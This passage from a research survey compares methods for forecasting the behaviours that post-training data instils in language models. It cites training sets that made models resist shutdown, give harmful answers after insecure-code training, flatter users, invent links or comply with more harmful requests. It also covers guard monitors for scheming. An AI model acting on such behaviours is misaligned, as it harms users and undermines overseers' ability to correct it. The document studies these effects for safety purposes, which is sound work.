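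Twenty-one machine learning researchers each read several of these datasets and guessed which of eight behaviors each dataset would cause. They named a behavior that the dataset did cause in 63 percent of trials. Random guessing would have been right 50 percent of the time, because most datasets caused several of the behaviors. GPT-5.6 Sol was right in 86 percent of trials, in large part because it often answered "resisting shutdown", which 67 percent of the datasets caused. Giving that answer every time would have been about as accurate as the researchers were. The researchers named the behavior that the dataset was built to cause in 21 percent of trials and the model did so in 57 percent, compared with 12.5 percent for random guessing.

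These datasets are a difficult case for counting attributes. Three language models acting as auditors all chose the wrong behavior for 20 percent of them, even with a list to choose from. A labeller that fills in attributes such as topic and tone could easily miss the same cues. But Ye and colleagues selected the datasets partly because language models misjudged them, so ordinary post-training data should be easier to read. Some of the effects also did not recur when the researchers trained on the same data again.

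The side effects seem to come mostly from the data rather than the model. Ye and colleagues fine-tuned five other models on every dataset, and 72 percent of the datasets caused the behavior in all five. That share was 53 percent among datasets that all three auditors misjudged and 84 percent among those that none misjudged. The effects that are hardest to predict from reading the data therefore depend more on which model is trained.

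### Forecasts from a model's internals

A model's response to training text might give a sign of future misbehavior even when the text itself does not. *From Data to Behavior* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied datasets that make a model favor something the text never mentions, such as pandas, an effect called subliminal learning. People and language models had screened the examples and found nothing related to the favored subject, and no attribute that a reader could label would reveal the effect.

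Their method runs the untrained model on each example and averages its activations at the last token. It then adds this average to the model's activations while the model answers a test question, such as what its favorite animal is:

$$\tilde{a} = a + \alpha \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i$$

Here $a$ is the activation at some layer for the test question, $h_i$ is the activation for training example $i$ at the same layer, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. The altered model's answers are a forecast of what the original model would say after fine-tuning. For the panda data, the forecast took 449 seconds on one processor, compared with 2,519 for fine-tuning.

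The table shows the percentage of answers from Qwen3-14B that named each subject.

| Subject | Before fine-tuning | Forecast | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4 | 25.8 | 30.0 |
| The UK | 5.4 | 13.0 | 11.2 |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4 | 22.0 | 98.4 |
| New York City | 75.8 | 83.0 | 3.4 |

Two forecasts are close. The one for Reagan has the right direction but greatly underestimates the change, and the one for New York City is wrong in both direction and size. Wang and colleagues tried strengths from 0 to 8 and reported the best, so even the close results are not true forecasts. In a separate test with four Reagan examples, the forecast was 15.6 percent at a strength of 1, 17.6 percent at 2 and zero at 3, where the model started to produce nonsense. A developer who has not yet trained the model can't know which strength will give the most accurate forecast.

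The method also could not distinguish secure code from insecure code. It forecast unsafe answers to 45.1 percent of test prompts after training on secure code and 44.9 percent after insecure code, up from 40.8 percent. The actual rates were 47.9 and 45.4 percent, so both datasets made the model less safe, and secure code had a slightly larger effect.

*Where Do LLM Values Come From?* tries to forecast shifts in 265 values, such as playfulness, luxury and respect for intellectual property. The researchers ranked a model's values by giving it 43,960 requests that each set two values against each other. To forecast a shift, they represented each training example as the difference between two answers. For preference data, this was the preferred answer minus the rejected one, and for demonstrations, it was the training answer minus the answer the model would have given anyway. They measured how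 far each difference pointed in the direction of each value, averaged this over the dataset, and ranked the values by the average.

The forecast rankings generally correlated with the actual shifts, but refusal explains much of this. For some values, the test gives its highest score to a refusal, for example when a request would infringe someone's intellectual property. A model that starts to refuse more will score higher on all these values, so a method that detects only the change in refusals can appear to predict shifts in dozens of values. The researchers wrote a second test without refusals, and the safety-related values still tended to move together. The forecasts sometimes did better than refusal alone could explain, but the researchers call the overall results "somewhat inconclusive".

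One of their failures shows that counts of preference data can also be misleading. In a dataset meant to teach harmlessness, the preferred answers were safer than the rejected ones, but both were much less safe than what the model would have written. Training on this data made the model less safe. An analyst who counted the comparisons in which the safer answer was preferred would have found plenty of them.

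Text embeddings, which need no access to the model being trained, predicted shifts from demonstrations better than activations did. Activations worked better for preference data and for narrow datasets such as buggy code, where embeddings captured only ordinary programming questions. One percent of a dataset gave almost the same forecasts as all of it, so the method needs little compute, but this also means that the forecast reflects the average example. Whether a dataset of a million examples contained 40 of a given combination or none would hardly affect the forecast.

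Of the methods that use a model's internals, the one closest to counting combinations comes from the company Goodfire. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, used a sparse autoencoder, like the one Movva and colleagues trained, to find features in both the prompts and the answers of a preference dataset, and grouped related features into clusters. For each pairing of a prompt cluster $k$ with an answer cluster $m$, they calculated

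$$\Delta_{k,m} = \bar{u}_m(\text{prompts that express } k) - \bar{u}_m(\text{all other prompts})$$

where $\bar{u}_m$ is the average amount by which the preferred answer shows $m$ more than the rejected one does. Suppose preferred answers to physics questions exceed rejected ones by 0.30 on a scale of flattery, and preferred answers to everything else exceed them by 0.05. The difference is 0.25, which suggests that training will teach the model to flatter people who ask about physics.

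These predictions roughly held when Bhalla and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on Dolci, first on demonstrations and then on preferences, and compared the model before and after preference training. The model became more sycophantic about speculative physics and put more links, most of them invented, into answers on sensitive subjects. Across all such pairings of subject and behavior, the predicted and actual changes had an $R^2$ of 0.58. A second analysis, which looked for changes in answers across broad regions of the data, reached 0.90. They expected the first figure to be lower because many of the prompt clusters each make up only about 0.1 percent of the data and may be too small to change the model noticeably.

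Their broader analysis also correctly predicted that preference training on Dolci would make the model comply with more harmful requests. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* found the same decline in safety in Olmo 3, the model for which Dolci was made. A developer looking for missing attribute combinations would not have found one in either case, because the data contained comparisons about harmful requests and some of them rewarded the wrong answer.

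Bhalla and colleagues tested their forecasts on prompts from Dolci, so they predicted changes where training examples exist. If no prompt in the data expresses $k$, the method cannot make a forecast, because the first term of the formula has nothing to average. The method can therefore estimate what a model would learn from the data in each filled box, and a gap count lists the boxes where it cannot.

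Knowing the source of a behavior did not always let them prevent it either. When they removed the preference examples that encouraged questionable fan fiction, the model still learned some of the behavior. They found a much larger cluster of similar examples in the earlier demonstrations, which a count limited to the preference data would have missed.

### Predicting which prompts will go wrong

Li and colleagues' method comes closest to offering what a gap count does, because it predicts how badly a model will behave on particular kinds of prompt. They fine-tuned six models on insecure code or harmful advice, in 12 combinations of model and dataset. They then asked the models 822 questions that people had put to chatbots and that a model could plausibly answer harmfully. For each question, they measured how much the original model's activations differed in direction from its average activations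 on the training prompts.

The closer a question was to the training data, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be. The correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 for the fine-tuned models and −0.07 for the models before fine-tuning. These figures are for groups of up to 20 questions at similar distances, in the layer where the correlation was strongest. Predictions for single questions would be less accurate. In the advice datasets, questions that leave the model more freedom also tended to be closer to the training data, which could explain part of the correlation. The insecure code dataset did not show this tendency.

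Format mattered as much as the earlier cases of lopsided data would suggest. Li and colleagues wrote the same content as either requests for advice or coding tasks. For example, a user who asks about music might get the recorder answer in a chat or as the output of a short program. Changing the format reduced misalignment on the usual test questions, which are in chat form, by 52.5 percent on average. A developer could have labelled the format of each example without looking inside the model.

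These results are compatible with counting gaps, even though the worst behavior occurred nearest to the data. The data taught bad behavior, and distance predicted how far it would spread. If the data taught refusal instead, the same reasoning suggests that refusal would spread to nearby prompts and fail to reach distant ones. Distance would then work like a graded gap count that doesn't require anyone to choose attributes. Li and colleagues tested only harmful data, so it is unknown whether distance predicts the spread of good behavior equally well.

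Distance also failed to predict how harmful the answers were when the questions differed only in wording. Li and colleagues paraphrased eight questions or added random tokens to them. This often changed how harmful the answers were, and the correlation with distance fell to between −0.23 and 0.07. A direction fitted to the fine-tuned model's own answers predicted these changes better, but a developer can only fit it after training.

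There is a theoretical reason to be careful about distance. Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues, in *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, studied how fine-tuning on a few examples changes a model's output elsewhere. In the simplest case, the output is a weighted sum of the inputs, and training changes the output on one example $x_1$ by $r$ while moving the weights as little as possible. The output on any other input $x$ then changes by

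$$r \cdot \frac{x \cdot x_1}{\lVert x_1 \rVert^2}$$

If $x_1 = (1, 0)$ and $r = 1$, the output at (0, 1), which is 1.4 units away, does not change, while the output at (10, 0), which is 9 units away, changes by 10. Training on one input changes the output at another only if both outputs depend on the same weights.

Awasthi and colleagues proved a more general version for models that are not simple sums. If the weight changes needed to fit the new examples overlap with those that affect the output on other inputs, some side effect is unavoidable. Their lower bound on the side effect gets weaker as the number of fine-tuning examples grows. In their experiments, which used linear models and a small attention network but no language models, this overlap predicted the side effects, but distance between inputs did not. Penalizing large weight changes did not prevent the side effects.

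The two findings about distance are compatible because Li and colleagues measured the angle between activations and ignored their length. By that measure, (10, 0) and (1, 0) are as close as possible, which gives the right prediction. The theory is a bigger problem for attribute labels, because two conversations may depend on different weights even if they share a topic, language and format, or on the same weights even if they share none of the attributes on the analyst's list.

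### What a gap count could add

The methods forecast different things, so their scores can't be ranked against each other.

| Method | What it forecasts | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | whether a dataset will make a kind of failure more common | AUROC 0.80 | same forecast for every setting |
| Wang and colleagues | how far one preference will shift | right direction for 3 of 4 subjects in one model | strength chosen by best result |
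| *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* | which of 265 values will rise or fall | mostly positive correlations | refusal explains much of it |
| Bhalla and colleagues | how answers will change, overall or for a kind of prompt | $R^2$ 0.90 overall, 0.58 by kind of prompt | no forecast where data are missing |
| Li and colleagues | on which prompts a harmful habit will appear | correlation −0.73 | fails for changes in wording |
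| Counting gaps | on which combinations behavior may fail | no direct test | depends on the list of attributes |

A developer deciding whether to use a dataset would learn more from Chen and colleagues' forecast than from a list of gaps, but the list could then help them decide where to test the model. The forecast might show that sycophancy is likely to increase, but it doesn't distinguish between English chat and Swahili conversations with tools. A gap count suggests specific settings to check, and nobody has to name the failure in advance. Bogin and colleagues' rule for computer programs makes the same kind of prediction for each example, but it requires an exact list of parts, which conversations don't have.

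The strongest alternative to counting missing attribute combinations is measuring how far a prompt is from the training data in the model's activations. This needs no labels, gives every prompt a score, and can register similarities that an analyst didn't think of. But the scores are harder to act on, because a developer can't tell from a large distance what kind of conversation to write, as they can from a missing combination such as "harmful request, tools available". Nobody appears to have compared the two methods on the same model.

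There is also still no direct test of combination coverage on a complete post-training set. Lyu and Rahmani's audit of safety preferences comes close. Their five verdicts allow ten kinds of comparison between a better and a worse answer, and they report that their 465 training pairs do not include all ten. In most pairs, a helpful answer is preferred to an unjustified refusal, and in a smaller group, a justified refusal is preferred to a harmful answer. They did not check whether the trained model fails on the missing kinds of comparison.

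*Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection* (2025) tested whether counts of word sequences in pretraining data help detect a model's wrong answers better than a simpler predictor, the model's own confidence in its words. On a set of trivia questions, the best classifier that used only confidence was 77.3 percent accurate. Adding the counts raised the best result to 78.2 percent, a difference well within the margin of error. Many sequences of four or more words never appeared in the training data, so their absence was weak evidence about any particular answer, as it is with combinations of many attributes.

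*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) trained guard models on sets of failure examples that differed in variety, then tested them on kinds of failure absent from the training data. More variety reliably helped them catch scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developers, but for other failures it made little difference or made detection worse. Guard models judge conversations and don't take part in them, so these results are indirect evidence about assistants. They are still a reason to test whether filling a particular gap helps before assuming that a higher coverage score means a safer model.
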